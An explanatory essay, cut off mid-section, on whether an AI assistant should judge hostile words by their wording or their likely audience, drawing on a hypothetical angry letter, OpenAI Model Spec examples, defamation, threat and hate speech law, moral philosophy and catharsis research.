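# Private Venting and Transmitted Speech: Should an AI Assistant Judge Hostile Words by Their Audience?

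## What is the difference between private venting and transmitted speech?

Some people who bring anger to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are venting, which means expressing anger to relieve it, without aiming to reach the person it concerns. Others want words to send. What they write can look exactly alike. The difference is transmission, which happens when words reach someone other than their writer and the assistant, for instance because the writer sends, posts or shows them. An assistant has to respond before any transmission happens, so its makers have to decide how much the likely audience should count.

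### One letter, four destinations

Suppose a dispatcher at a delivery firm believes that her manager, Colin Marsh, blamed her for his own scheduling mistake and that she lost a promotion over it. She writes in a letter: "You are a liar and a coward, Colin. You let me take the fall for your mess and smiled while you did it. I hope it costs you everything." Colin is the target of the letter. A target is any person or group the hostile words are about, even if they never receive them.

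She might type this into a chat with an assistant and then close the window. She might write it as a letter to Colin that she never intends to send. She might email it to him, or post it online with his full name and the name of the firm, where colleagues, customers and strangers can read it.

There are two ways to judge these versions. Surface-form assessment means judging language by its wording alone, such as whether it contains slurs, insults or threats. Audience-sensitive assessment means judging language by who will probably receive it and what will probably follow.

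| Destination | Surface-form assessment | Audience-sensitive assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the assistant | Two insults and a wish for Colin's ruin; no slur, no threat | Colin never reads it. The main concern is whether the dispatcher ends up calmer or angrier. |
| Unsent letter | The same | Much like the chat, except that a finished letter is easy to send later, and someone else may find it. |
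| Email to Colin | The same | Colin reads it, and he still has power over her job. |
| Public post | The same | Colin's colleagues and strangers read it too. Some may join in, and she cannot take it back from people who have copied it. |

A reviewer who judges only the wording has to give the same answer for all four rows. The reviewer might accept "coward" everywhere or nowhere, but the answer cannot change with the destination.

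Judging words by their audience is sometimes stricter than judging them by their wording. A reviewer who looks only at wording would pass the sentence "Colin locks up alone on Thursdays and leaves by the back gate around nine," because it contains no insult. In a private chat it is a detail about a workplace, but people who hate Colin could use it to find him if it were posted in a public thread they read. Judging by audience is more lenient when the dispatcher types a slur to the assistant and then deletes it, because no other person has read it, although the wording is just as bad. The two methods agree in many cases, such as a civil complaint to the personnel department or a threat of violence that she emails to Colin.

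The destination of a text can change within minutes. The journalist Amanda Caswell (2026), in *I almost ruined a relationship with one text*, describes a ChatGPT prompt that she uses to slow herself down before she replies in an argument. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, addressed the same moment in its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help her think it over, but it should not treat its forecast of her regret as a decision she has already made. The choice to send remains hers. The assistant usually cannot check where a text will go, so it may be helping with a diary entry that the user later sends as an email.

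### Who could come to harm

Transmitted speech can most obviously harm Colin. An email can frighten or humiliate him, and a public post can damage his name with people who have never met him and will never hear his side. These harms depend on the words being transmitted, but the dispatcher need not intend that. If a colleague reads the draft over her shoulder and repeats it to Colin, it has been transmitted just as if she had sent it.

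Venting may harm the dispatcher herself, even if she never sends the words to anyone, by making her angrier. Experiments are needed to test whether venting reduces anger or increases it, and the answer may depend on who is listening. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of how people imagine using chatbots to cope with emotions, young American adults described working through strong feelings with an AI before confronting someone. One man recalled once ending up having to apologise. At other times the chatbot agreed with him, which strengthened his conviction. These few personal accounts can't establish how common either result is, but they do show that a private conversation can change what a person later says to others.

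The words may also matter to anyone the writer later attacks, whether that is Colin or somebody the letter never mentions. They would matter as a sign of what the writer may do, not because reading them causes injury, and such a sign can appear in a private chat as easily as in a public post. Judging how much weight to give it is part of threat assessment, the professional practice of working out who is moving towards violence.

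This danger is easily confused with the harm that words do to their reader, but the remedies are quite different. If the dispatcher leaves her letter in the drawer, Colin is safe from its contents, but not from her if she means to hurt him. An audience-sensitive assistant therefore needs to consider more than whether anyone else will read a message. Under the second half of the definition, it must also consider what will probably follow, which could include violence.

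### The assistant as listener and as author

When the dispatcher vents to the assistant, the hostile words are hers and the assistant replies to them. But if she asks it to write the letter for her and "make it hurt", the assistant writes the hostile words itself.

In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers used chatbots to talk with people who had posted toxic comments online. Some of them vented about moderators, who were not part of the conversation. Others got angry at the chatbot itself, and one asked whether its "actual purpose" was "to piss me off". A human listener might have taken offence or passed the remarks on.

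A listener can also steer a person towards transmission. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), a study of emotional support from one or several AI agents, describes a user who is angry with a former classmate called James. One agent suggests an open and honest conversation with James. The user answers that the two have already talked, and that James turned the complaint around. The suggestion is conventional and sensible, but it would move the anger from a private exchange to its target.

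The Associated Press article *‘I had AI write my breakup text’* (2026) reports that people increasingly use AI for personal messages, including love letters, wedding vows and breakup texts. An angry letter to a manager is a similar use. The assistant is more involved when it writes such a letter than when it listens to the dispatcher vent, because it may supply insults she would not have thought of and could produce twenty versions for her to choose from.

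An assistant can slip from listening to hostile words into writing them without being asked. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, includes a user who complains, "I hate my coworker. He types so slow". OpenAI approves a sympathetic reply and marks as a violation one that makes sarcastic jokes about the coworker. The coworker hears neither reply, so neither harms him, but in the rejected one the assistant writes new abuse for someone who only wanted to complain. The same document approves of comic insults when a balding professor asks for some about himself.

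Editing falls somewhere in between. If the dispatcher pastes in her own angry letter and asks for better grammar, the assistant only improves how her anger is worded. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models to go along with limited requests of this kind, even for text they would not be allowed to write from scratch, reasoning that the user already has the material and a corrected copy adds little risk. This argument is slightly weaker for a letter about to go to Colin than for one that stays in a drawer, since a well-written attack may do more damage than a garbled one.

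Someone could therefore hold that an assistant should hear out nearly anything but write very little that is hostile.

### Insults, group abuse and threats

The words "liar" and "coward" in the letter insult Colin for what he did. Suppose he walks with a cane, and the dispatcher adds a slur for disabled people. The letter would then abuse all disabled people as well as Colin. They are a protected group, meaning people who share a trait covered by hate speech rules, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. If she posted the letter publicly, some of them would read it.

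OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* barred its models from generating hateful content against protected groups, and users could not lift the ban. Gratuitous abuse of an individual was off only by default, so a user could ask for it if no other rule prohibited it. The *Model Spec* applied the same distinction to exclusion in a pair of examples about roommate ads, where the model should write an ad that rules out parents but decline to include "no white people". Both ads would go to the same public, so the difference between them comes from the category of person, not the audience.

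Threats are different again. Suppose the dispatcher adds, "I'll be waiting by your car on Thursday." If she emails this, Colin has reason to be afraid whether or not she means it, and the fear is itself a harm. If she types it to the assistant and sends it to no one, it frightens nobody, but it may still help indicate whether she will attack him. "I hope it costs you everything" is harder to classify because it wishes for harm without promising to cause any. A reviewer who judges by wording needs a rule for such sentences.

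A user can also state violent intent without asking for anything. In OpenAI's 2025 example, a user writes only "I want to shoot someone." The approved reply suggests talking to a trusted person or seeking professional support. OpenAI rated a flat "I can't help with that" as a minor fault and a reply offering advice on getting a gun as a violation.

### Some terms about assistants

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, often out of the user's sight, by the model's maker or a company building a product on the model. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls these instructions dry and fairly straightforward, citing one that told an earlier Claude model to leave out bullet points when asked. A system prompt can reveal a lot about where a user's words will go. If it describes a private anger journal, the dispatcher's letter will probably stay there, but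 if it describes a tool for drafting work emails, Colin will probably read the letter.

A safety classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories such as harassment or threats, so that a company can block or investigate a message. In its *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes monitoring and real-time safeguards that may block or limit certain outputs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) point outside developers to moderation tools for their own products. A classifier that processes one message at a time can use only the wording, while one that processes the whole conversation also has some evidence about the audience.

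A refusal is a reply in which the assistant declines all or part of a request. In the roommate example, the model leaves out the racial exclusion and writes the rest of the ad. Similarly, it could decline to write the slur for the dispatcher but still help her describe what Colin did.

An agent is an assistant that can act through other software, for example by searching files or sending messages. With an ordinary chatbot, the dispatcher has to copy the letter into an email herself, whereas an agent can send it for her if she asks. In 2025, OpenAI named sending an email as an action that may be difficult or impossible to reverse, and asked for extra care with it. The agent at least has the address, but it cannot control whom Colin forwards the letter to.

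### The question and the two positions

Should an assistant judge hostile language by who will probably receive it and what will follow, or by the words themselves?

The first argument for judging the words themselves is that an assistant can read the letter but has only the dispatcher's word that it will stay in a drawer, and a private text can be emailed in seconds. A rule about wording also applies equally to everyone and is fairly easy to explain, and users can't get around it by promising to keep the result private. Some people would go further and say that a degrading sentence about disabled people is wrong to produce even if no one ever reads it.

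People on the other side focus on whether the words injure anyone. A letter that Colin never learns of cannot humiliate him. A rule about wording treats a woman swearing alone at midnight the same as one who denounces her manager to thousands of readers, and it allows the polite sentence about the back gate. Turning away the woman who is alone also does harm if she loses a chance to think before she acts. They accept that the assistant will often have to guess at the audience, but they argue that ignoring the audience is also a guess, because it treats every destination as the same.

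Evidence that venting reliably makes people angrier would weaken the case for allowing hostile words in private, but it wouldn't affect Colin's interest in an unsent letter. The worry about guessing would weaken if evidence showed that assistants can tell a draft from a diary entry. Neither finding would affect the belief that some words are wrong whoever reads them, because that is a moral claim.

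The two positions can be combined. A company could forbid slurs outright and judge ordinary insults by their audience. OpenAI's revised Model Spec has room for both kinds of reasoning. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec describes minimising harm as both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

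## Do law and ethics condemn hostile words that no one else receives?

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill considers the opinion that corn-dealers are "starvers of the poor". He thinks no one should interfere with it when it circulates in print, but he would let the authorities punish a man who shouts it to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or who hands it round the same mob on a placard. Mill treats the placard differently from a newspaper, though both are written, because he cares about who receives the words and what they will probably do next.

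This is audience-sensitive assessment, and it gives fairly clear answers for two versions of the dispatcher's letter to her manager, Colin Marsh. There is no mob in a private chat, but there may be one in a public thread full of people who already hate Colin. The email to Colin is harder because it doesn't instigate anyone. Mill's broader principle in the same paragraph, that society may restrain acts which harm others without justifiable cause, could cover an email that terrifies Colin, but neither that principle nor the one about instigation covers a letter that stays in a drawer.

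### Defamation needs a reader

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, which exists only in other people's minds. In England and the United States, the person suing must therefore prove publication, meaning that the words reached at least one person other than the one they were about. If the dispatcher emails her letter to Colin alone, he cannot sue her for libel, however false it is. If she copies in the personnel department, he might be able to, although a court could well treat "coward" as opinion, and she would have a defence to "liar" if it were true.

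A writer can be responsible for an unintended reader if she should have foreseen him. In *Huth v Huth* (1915), a butler opened an unsealed envelope out of curiosity, and the English Court of Appeal found no publication because the sender had no reason to expect this. In *Theaker v Richardson* (1962), a husband opened a sealed letter addressed to his wife, and the same court accepted a jury's finding that the sender should have foreseen it.

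The closest parallel to a chatbot in the old cases is a typist. In *Pullman v Walter Hill* (1891), the Court of Appeal held that a company had published a letter when its managing director dictated it to a clerk. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reached a similar result for New York in *Ostrowe v. Lee* (1931). A clerk can come to think less of the person described in the letter. It is much less clear that Colin has any reputation with a language model, so a draft that only the model processes probably doesn't injure his reputation. That might change if an employee of the AI company read it.

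### Threats and what the speaker knew

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hostile speech, but not true threats. The free-speech group FIRE quotes the Supreme Court's definition, in which the speaker "means to communicate a serious expression of an intent to commit" unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker must be communicating, though the target doesn't have to be the person who hears the threat. The threat must also be one of violence, which is the first of two requirements in CTEC's legal guide, *Balancing First Amendment Protections While Navigating “True Threats” Against Local Officials*. The dispatcher's "I hope it costs you everything" would not meet that requirement.

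The Court first drew this line in *Watts v. United States* (1969). Eighteen-year-old Robert Watts said at a rally in Washington that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The justices reversed his conviction, calling the remark political hyperbole and noting its setting, its conditional wording and his listeners' laughter. They doubted the lower court's view of the intent required for a conviction but did not settle the question. As the think tank AEI notes, the Court has since explained that the word "true" in "true threat" separates threats from jests and exaggerations that, in context, convey no real possibility of violence.

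*Virginia v. Black* (2003) involved two cross burnings, a symbol of racial terror in the American South. Ku Klux Klan members burned one cross at their own rally, with the landowner's permission. Other men tried to burn one in a Black neighbour's yard. The justices allowed Virginia to ban cross burning intended to intimidate, and said a speaker can make a threat without planning to carry it out. But they refused to restore the conviction of the rally's leader, because the trial judge had told jurors they could infer his intent from the burning alone. In effect, that instruction applied surface-form assessment to a symbol, giving jurors no reason to treat an audience of Klansmen differently from a frightened family.

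Anthony Elonis posted violent fantasies about his estranged wife on Facebook, styled as rap lyrics. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if a reasonable person would foresee the posts being taken as threats, and it did. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that the federal threats statute required more than negligence. The Court did not decide how much more, or whether the First Amendment set any requirement of its own.

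In 2023 the Supreme Court settled what the First Amendment requires in prosecutions for threats. Billy Counterman had sent the musician Coles Whalen unwanted Facebook messages for two years, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. One message told her to die. Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* reports that a Colorado court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for stalking. Under the new rule, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Counterman v. Colorado*, prosecutors must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would see the messages as threatening violence. They do not have to show that the speaker wanted to frighten anyone.

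The justices disagreed about how much protection this gives. Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, worried that people unsure where the line falls would hold back statements that were not threats. Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness was too low a standard for threat cases generally, and imagined a student going to prison for sending a classmate violent lyrics. Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, would have required no proof of the speaker's awareness because, she argued, true threats have little value and do great harm. But none of them was discussing a person who had spoken to nobody, and MTSU quotes the Court's description of a reckless speaker as someone who knows how others could take his statements and "delivers them anyway".

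Suppose the dispatcher types "I'll be waiting by your car on Thursday" to an assistant and believes that no human will ever see it. She is not ignoring a risk that a reader will feel threatened, because she doesn't think there is a reader. If she emails the same sentence to Colin as a joke, she may well be ignoring that risk.

A public post complicates this because it has several audiences at once. Security Boulevard's *True Threats and True Crimes* (2026) uses the term "context collapse" for what happens when people with different assumptions read the same message, so that satire for one group looks like a threat to another. Its example is a meme that former FBI director James Comey posted, which it describes as protected political expression. Knowing a post's intended audience is therefore not enough for an assistant, because the people most likely to misread it are often those the writer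 did not have in mind.

Words can also be evidence in a threat case without being the alleged threat. In a ruling described by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a defendant argued that he had made his statements while playing a character in the online game Roblox. Prosecutors replied that there is no "avatar" exception for true threats, but the court rejected their argument. As evidence that he was contemplating violence, the prosecutors also offered entries from a keylogger that his worried uncle had put on his computer. A keylogger records what someone types, whether or not it is sent. In one entry, the defendant had typed that he wanted to attack the Austin police.

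### Incitement

Incitement law is the closest modern counterpart to Mill's example of the mob. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a rally on a farm, in front of a television crew. The Court held that the state can punish advocacy only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. The speaker must intend the lawless action, a stricter requirement than the recklessness that suffices for threats. The test also presupposes listeners who could act soon, which someone typing alone does not have.

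In a 2026 ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a court called the line between threats and incitement unclear, "especially in cyberspace", and held that a true threat need not be imminent. So a threat posted online can lose its legal protection even if the threatened act is months away.

If the dispatcher posts the polite sentence about Colin leaving by the back gate on Thursdays, it probably falls outside both rules, because it contains no threat and doesn't urge anyone to act. An assistant that judged by audience could still have good reason not to help her post it. Criminal courts set high thresholds to protect speakers from prison, and declining to draft a post imposes much less on a speaker.

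### Sending, and staying at home

Several British offences require a person to send a message. Under the Malicious Communications Act 1988, a person commits an offence in England and Wales by sending someone a grossly offensive message in order to cause distress or anxiety. The Online Safety Act 2023 added an offence of sending a threat of death or serious harm. The sender must intend someone who encounters the message to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about that. The dispatcher commits neither offence if she leaves her letter in a drawer.

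Section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 goes further than the rest. It makes it an offence to send a grossly offensive or menacing message over a public communications network. In *DPP v Collins* (2006), a man had left racist phone messages at his MP's office. Lord Bingham held that the offence was complete when the man sent them, even if no one received them or took offence. He thought the section was meant to stop people misusing a public service. He asked whether the words would grossly offend the people they were about, who might not be the people on the line.

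This is probably the best legal precedent for judging words by their surface form. Read literally, it might cover a racist tirade typed to a chatbot over the internet, though a court would first have to decide that a prompt counts as a message. English judges have interpreted menace less literally. In 2010, after snow closed an airport, Paul Chambers tweeted that he would blow it up if it did not reopen. The High Court quashed his conviction in *Chambers v DPP* (2012), holding that a message is not menacing if it would not worry the people who could be expected to see it.

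The Public Order Act 1986 makes it an offence in England and Wales to use threatening, abusive or insulting words that are intended or likely to stir up racial hatred. But it exempts words spoken inside a dwelling and heard only by people in that dwelling or another one. Similar exceptions apply to the offences of stirring up hatred on grounds of religion or sexual orientation, and to some other offences of threatening or abusive behaviour.

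The exception protects talk at home but not everything a person does there. Someone who publishes racist material to the public from a bedroom can still commit an offence under a separate section. Someone who possesses such material with a view to its publication can too, even before anyone has read it. The possession offence is unusual because it covers unsent text, but it still depends on a plan to give that text an audience.

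Scotland left the exception out of its own law, the Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021, which came into force in 2024. Humza Yousaf, then the justice secretary, asked why someone who deliberately stirred up hatred against Muslims should have a defence just because it happened at home. Children and guests can absorb hatred at a dinner table and may go out and act on it. Opponents replied that people need somewhere to speak carelessly, and that police would have to question families about private conversations.

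Both sides of the Scottish debate were arguing about words that other people would hear. To commit the Scottish offence, a person must still behave in a threatening or abusive manner or communicate threatening or abusive material to another person. The person must also intend to stir up hatred, except in the case of race, where the likely effect can be enough. The Act removed the special protection for words spoken at home, but it still requires someone whose hatred the words might stir up. Someone writing alone in a notebook at home is in much the same legal position in Glasgow as in London.

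### Is a chatbot "another person"?

Words typed to an AI assistant can reach the company that runs it, unlike words in a notebook, and this difference matters under Florida's law on written threats. Section 836.10, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024), makes it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting or act of terrorism, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The law applies even if nobody views the threat.

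The earlier wording was narrower for ordinary threats. According to Justia's *2019 Florida Statutes* (2019), a written threat to kill or injure someone was an offence only if the writer sent it to that person or a member of their family. Threats of mass shootings had a separate clause. Courts applied even the old wording to social media. In *O'Leary v. State* (2013), which the law-firm page *Written Threat to Kill or Do Bodily Injury* summarises, a man put a threat on his Facebook page. The court found two steps in "sending": displaying the words where someone else could see them, and the person threatened or a relative then seeing them. Legislators rewrote the section in 2021, and the first step now appears to be enough.

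In September 2026, Carli Heller of Bonita Springs allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026), Claude's safety systems flagged the entry, a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police, and Heller now faces a charge under section 836.10. She said she used the chatbot like a "diary".

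The prosecution could argue that the company counts as the other person, because Florida's general definition of "person" includes corporations. The more natural argument is that Anthropic's reviewers are people, and that anything typed to Claude "may be viewed" by them. Oddly, the safety check that finds the threat would then also supply the reader who makes it criminal. If Heller had typed the same entry into a program that ran only on her own laptop, it would be hard to say that she had transmitted it to anyone.

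Her lawyers could reply that "may be viewed" should mean a realistic prospect, since a bare possibility would cover nearly all digital writing. They could also rely on *Counterman*. If she believed she was writing a diary, prosecutors would struggle to show that she knew others might read it as a threat and delivered it anyway. The state could answer that users of these services have had plenty of warning that staff may review chats. A charge doesn't settle these questions, and neither does Darren Zhou's earlier guilty plea in Florida, because detectives also matched him to anonymous messages his ex-girlfriend had received (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*).

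The software is unlikely to count as the other person. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who is responsible under the federal hacking law when an AI agent gets into a computer system. Techdirt reports the court's view that a person, not the tool, does the "accessing". This is only an analogy, since it concerns a different statute, and it leaves open which person does the accessing. But a court that treats an AI agent as a person's tool would probably not count a chatbot as someone who receives a message.

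Monitoring can add readers the user has forgotten about. In 2025 a 13-year-old in Florida typed "How to kill my friend in the middle of class" to ChatGPT on a school laptop. Euronews (2025) reports that Gaggle, a surveillance system, immediately alerted the campus officer, who apprehended the boy. He said he was joking with a friend. He had asked a question, not said he would do anything, so his words fit poorly under a law against making threats, even though the school had reason to check on him.

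### The case for wrongs without an audience

Some wrongs are not crimes, such as breaking a promise to the dead or gloating over a rival's illness. Someone could accept all the legal rules above and still think the dispatcher does wrong when, alone, she types a slur about disabled people because Colin walks with a cane.

One reason is that contempt may be wrong in itself. Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that every human being is owed respect, and that holding someone in contempt denies them that respect. The philosopher Rima Basu has argued that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, not only by what we do to them. On such a view, disabled people have a complaint against the dispatcher even if they never learn of the contempt.

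"You let me take the fall for your mess" expresses resentment, which treats Colin as someone who could have behaved better and should answer for it. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson described this kind of anger as part of treating people as responsible adults. A slur about Colin's disability expresses contempt. It treats him as inferior, along with many people who have never met the dispatcher, without holding him responsible for anything. The argument from contempt is therefore much stronger against the slur than against "liar" or "coward", and it gives little support to a general ban on angry words.

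Kant also supplies a reply, because he conceded that people sometimes cannot help inwardly looking down on others and placed the offence in showing it outwardly. Typing to a machine falls between the two. It is more deliberate than a passing thought, since the dispatcher chooses the word and types it, but she isn't showing her contempt to anyone. She may not even believe what the slur expresses. People in a rage often use the worst word they can think of and would disown it an hour later.

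A second reply is that a wrong needs a victim, and nobody has been hurt. Thomas Nagel questioned that inference in *Death* (1970), arguing that it is bad for a man if his friends ridicule him behind his back, even if he never suffers from it. Arthur Ripstein gives a clearer case in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006). A stranger who naps in your bed while you are out, leaving everything as it was, has wronged you without harming you. These examples show that unnoticed wrongs are possible. But the friends ridicule the man to one another, and the stranger uses something that belongs to you. To extend the point to the dispatcher, one would have to show that Colin has a claim over what she writes about him in private. Most people would find that claim too large, because it would make every honest diary a wrong against the people it describes.

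### The habit argument

Another argument is that hostile words harm the person who writes them. A 2026 post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom draws on Aristotle's view that actions form habits and the Buddhist philosopher Śāntideva's warning that anger damages the angry person. It adds the Confucian idea that polite customs train people to be considerate. On this view, someone who keeps raging at a chatbot is practising to be an angrier person, and other people will later suffer for it.

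The post is about rudeness to the AI. Its author thinks that a person who comes home furious and takes it out on ChatGPT has hurt nobody and need not feel guilty, especially if venting is a conscious choice. The author's concern is repetition. Boyd (2025), in *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, is more relaxed. He finds no good reason to think that chatbots can suffer, and compares abusing them to swearing at an office printer that has jammed again, which he considers justified and cathartic.

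Neither piece deals directly with a user who is angry at a third party. The dispatcher isn't being rude to her listener, so she isn't practising bad manners in conversation. But Colin, unlike a printer, has feelings she could hurt when she sees him on Monday, and if the habit argument is right, she has spent the weekend practising contempt for him.

An obvious objection is that millions of people play violent video games without becoming violent. Love of All Wisdom replies that a player takes on a role in a fictional world, while someone typing to an assistant speaks as herself about her real life. The distinction is fair, though it would excuse a user who asked for a scene in which a character denounces a manager. The argument also depends on a prediction about behaviour, which experiments can test. If the prediction holds, the argument supports condemning a pattern of venting for its consequences.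 That reasoning is still audience-sensitive, since it considers later effects on other people, so it cannot establish that a single unheard sentence is wrong.

### Public hatred and acts of ranking

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes one of the best-known cases for hate speech laws in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), and his argument depends on the speech being visible. He imagines a Muslim man in New Jersey, walking with his two young children, who sees a sign telling people not to serve Muslims or let them in. Such a sign undermines what Waldron calls assurance, the confidence that one can go about ordinary life without having to defend one's right to be there, and it shows other bigots that they are not alone.

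No Muslim family sees a private slur, and no bigot is encouraged by it. Critics object that laws like the ones Waldron defends merely drive hatred underground. He is largely willing to accept that result, since hidden hatred leaves public assurance intact. His account therefore gives a strong reason to worry about the dispatcher's slur once she posts it, but almost none while it stays in a chat.

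Rae Langton's work seems at first to offer more support for judging the words themselves. *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) builds on J. L. Austin's observation that people do things in speaking, as when a judge passes sentence. When a legislator under apartheid said that Black people were not permitted to vote, he ranked them as inferior, took away their powers and made discrimination against them legitimate. His speech was itself an act of subordination, as well as a description or cause of it, so it was wrong whatever effects came later.

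But the legislator could do this only because he had authority. In *Subordinating Speech* (2012), Ishani Maitra explains how an ordinary person might acquire it. In her example, a man on a crowded subway car calls an Arab woman a terrorist and tells her to go home, while the other passengers stay silent. Maitra argues that by not objecting, they may give him the authority to speak for them, and his words can then rank the woman below everyone else in the car.

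In this argument, the speaker's authority comes from the passengers' silence. The dispatcher alone with a chatbot has no official authority, and no one is there whose silence could give her any. It would be strange to say that an assistant's polite reply gave her standing to rank disabled people. So although Langton and Maitra locate the wrong in the act rather than in its later effects, the act needs a social setting that private venting lacks.

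Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argue in *Slurring Words* (2013) that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and that using one breaks the prohibition whatever the speaker means. Their theory does not depend on listeners, so it fits a rule about wording. But the prohibition presumably exists to protect people from hearing the word or being called it, and it is not obvious that those people have any interest in extending it to slurs no one else hears.

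### When the assistant writes the words

Some of these arguments change if the dispatcher asks an assistant to compose the abuse instead of writing it herself. The argument from contempt gets weaker in one respect, because a novelist can write a bigot's speech without despising anyone, and a model probably doesn't despise anyone either. Any contempt would have to come from the dispatcher, or perhaps from a company that treated such requests as unimportant. The habit argument still applies to the dispatcher. She gets less practice from asking for an insult than from writing one, but asking takes so little effort that she may ask for many more.

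Complicity means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by helping with it, and it applies to an author far more than to a listener. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, will push for criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Moral complicity is broader, since someone can be complicit in cruelty that breaks no law. If the dispatcher sends Colin a letter designed to break him, whoever made it more wounding bears some of the responsibility.

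But a helper is complicit only if the person they help does something wrong. If writing the letter wasn't wrong and she keeps it in a drawer, the assistant isn't complicit in anything. The assistant, though, has to write the letter before she decides whether to send it. A human ghostwriter in that position would be responsible for the risk that she sends it, and would reasonably care how likely that was and how badly it would hurt Colin. This gives the assistant a reason to consider the audience, and to be more careful with a finished letter addressed to Colin than with a rant that only makes sense to her.

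In an earlier article, *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981), Waldron argued that people can have a right to do things that are morally wrong, in the sense that others should not stop them. If the dispatcher's private slur is wrong, she may still have a right to type it without interference, but that right does not entitle her to help. An assistant that declines to write the slur leaves her free to write it herself, while one that ends the conversation because she has written it takes away a listener she may need.

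The arguments about hate speech apply differently when the assistant is the author, because the user receives its words. Langton developed her account partly to explain how pornography, which people often look at alone, might subordinate women. She thought this depended on whether pornography had authority with the people who consumed it. If users treat an assistant as a source of sound judgement, its contemptuous remark about disabled people could have an authority that the dispatcher's own outburst lacks, and the user reading it might be disabled. This worry is strongest when the assistant volunteers the contempt as its own opinion, and weak when a user dictates a sentence and asks it to check the spelling.

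Waldron was writing about signs and posters, but his idea of assurance can also be extended to a company's decision about what its assistant will write, which is not private in the way that one chat is. People can find out that a product used by millions will compose degrading material about them for anyone who asks, and knowing this might make them less confident of their standing even if they never see an example. This gives some support to company rules that single out protected groups. The argument does not apply to the insults aimed at Colin, because he loses no standing as a citizen when other people learn that an assistant will help an employee call her manager a coward in private.

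## Does venting reduce anger?

If the habit argument is right, the dispatcher will be angrier with Colin on Monday if she spends the weekend raging about him to an assistant. Many people would expect her to be calmer, because they think anger builds up when someone holds it in. Psychologists call this the catharsis hypothesis, the claim that expressing anger discharges it and so reduces later anger and aggression.

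Anger is a feeling, while aggression is behaviour intended to harm someone. The dispatcher could feel much better after a long rant and still be harsher with Colin on Monday. Many experimenters therefore measure both anger and aggression, and the results don't always match.

### From hysteria to hammering nails

The hypothesis began as a theory about illness. In *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud described patients with paralyses, pains and tics that they traced to distressing memories. They reported that a symptom disappeared once the patient, usually under hypnosis, recalled the event behind it, felt the emotion again and put it into words. They believed that a strong reaction to an event, from tears to revenge, discharges the emotion, and that suppressing the reaction leaves the emotion attached to the memory. They thought revenge was fully cathartic, but that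 "language serves as a substitute for action" and works almost as well.

Breuer and Freud had two kinds of speech in mind: answering an insult, which is transmitted to its target, and a lament or confession, which needs a listener but can be made to someone other than the target. They also wrote that a humiliated person could recover without any outburst, by putting the facts right in their own mind and considering their own worth.

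The popular version of the theory kept the outburst and mostly dropped the rest. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), Brad Bushman calls it the hydraulic model, in which anger builds up like fluid in a closed container and a person who never releases any will eventually explode. He quotes a self-help author who tells readers to picture an enemy's face on a pillow and punch it.

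Breuer and Freud had only case histories, with no comparison group of untreated patients. In one of the first experiments, in 1959, R. H. Hornberger had an accomplice insult the participants. Half of them then pounded nails for ten minutes. When all the participants later got a chance to criticise the accomplice, those who had pounded nails were more hostile.

By 1973 the psychologist Albert Bandura was calling for a moratorium on catharsis theory and on venting in therapy. Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the evidence in 1977 and concluded that venting does not reduce aggression and, if anything, increases it. The one exception they allowed was physical arousal, such as raised blood pressure, which can fall after someone hits back at the person who provoked them, provided they don't expect retaliation. Attacking a substitute does not have this effect.

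Geen and Quanty also pointed out that aggression often declines simply with time, as *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects of violent video games?* recounts. If the dispatcher rants for an hour and feels calmer, she can't tell whether the ranting or the passage of time calmed her. A good test of catharsis therefore needs a comparison group that waits just as long without venting.

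### The punching-bag experiments

In 1999 Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack published two experiments on the effects of believing in catharsis. The American Psychological Association's press release, *Despite Popular Myth That "Venting" Reduces Anger, There Is No Scientific Basis*, describes both. In the first, 360 students read a fake newspaper article that either recommended venting anger on an object or debunked the idea. The researchers also angered half of the students. Angry students who had read the favourable article were the most eager to hit a punching bag.

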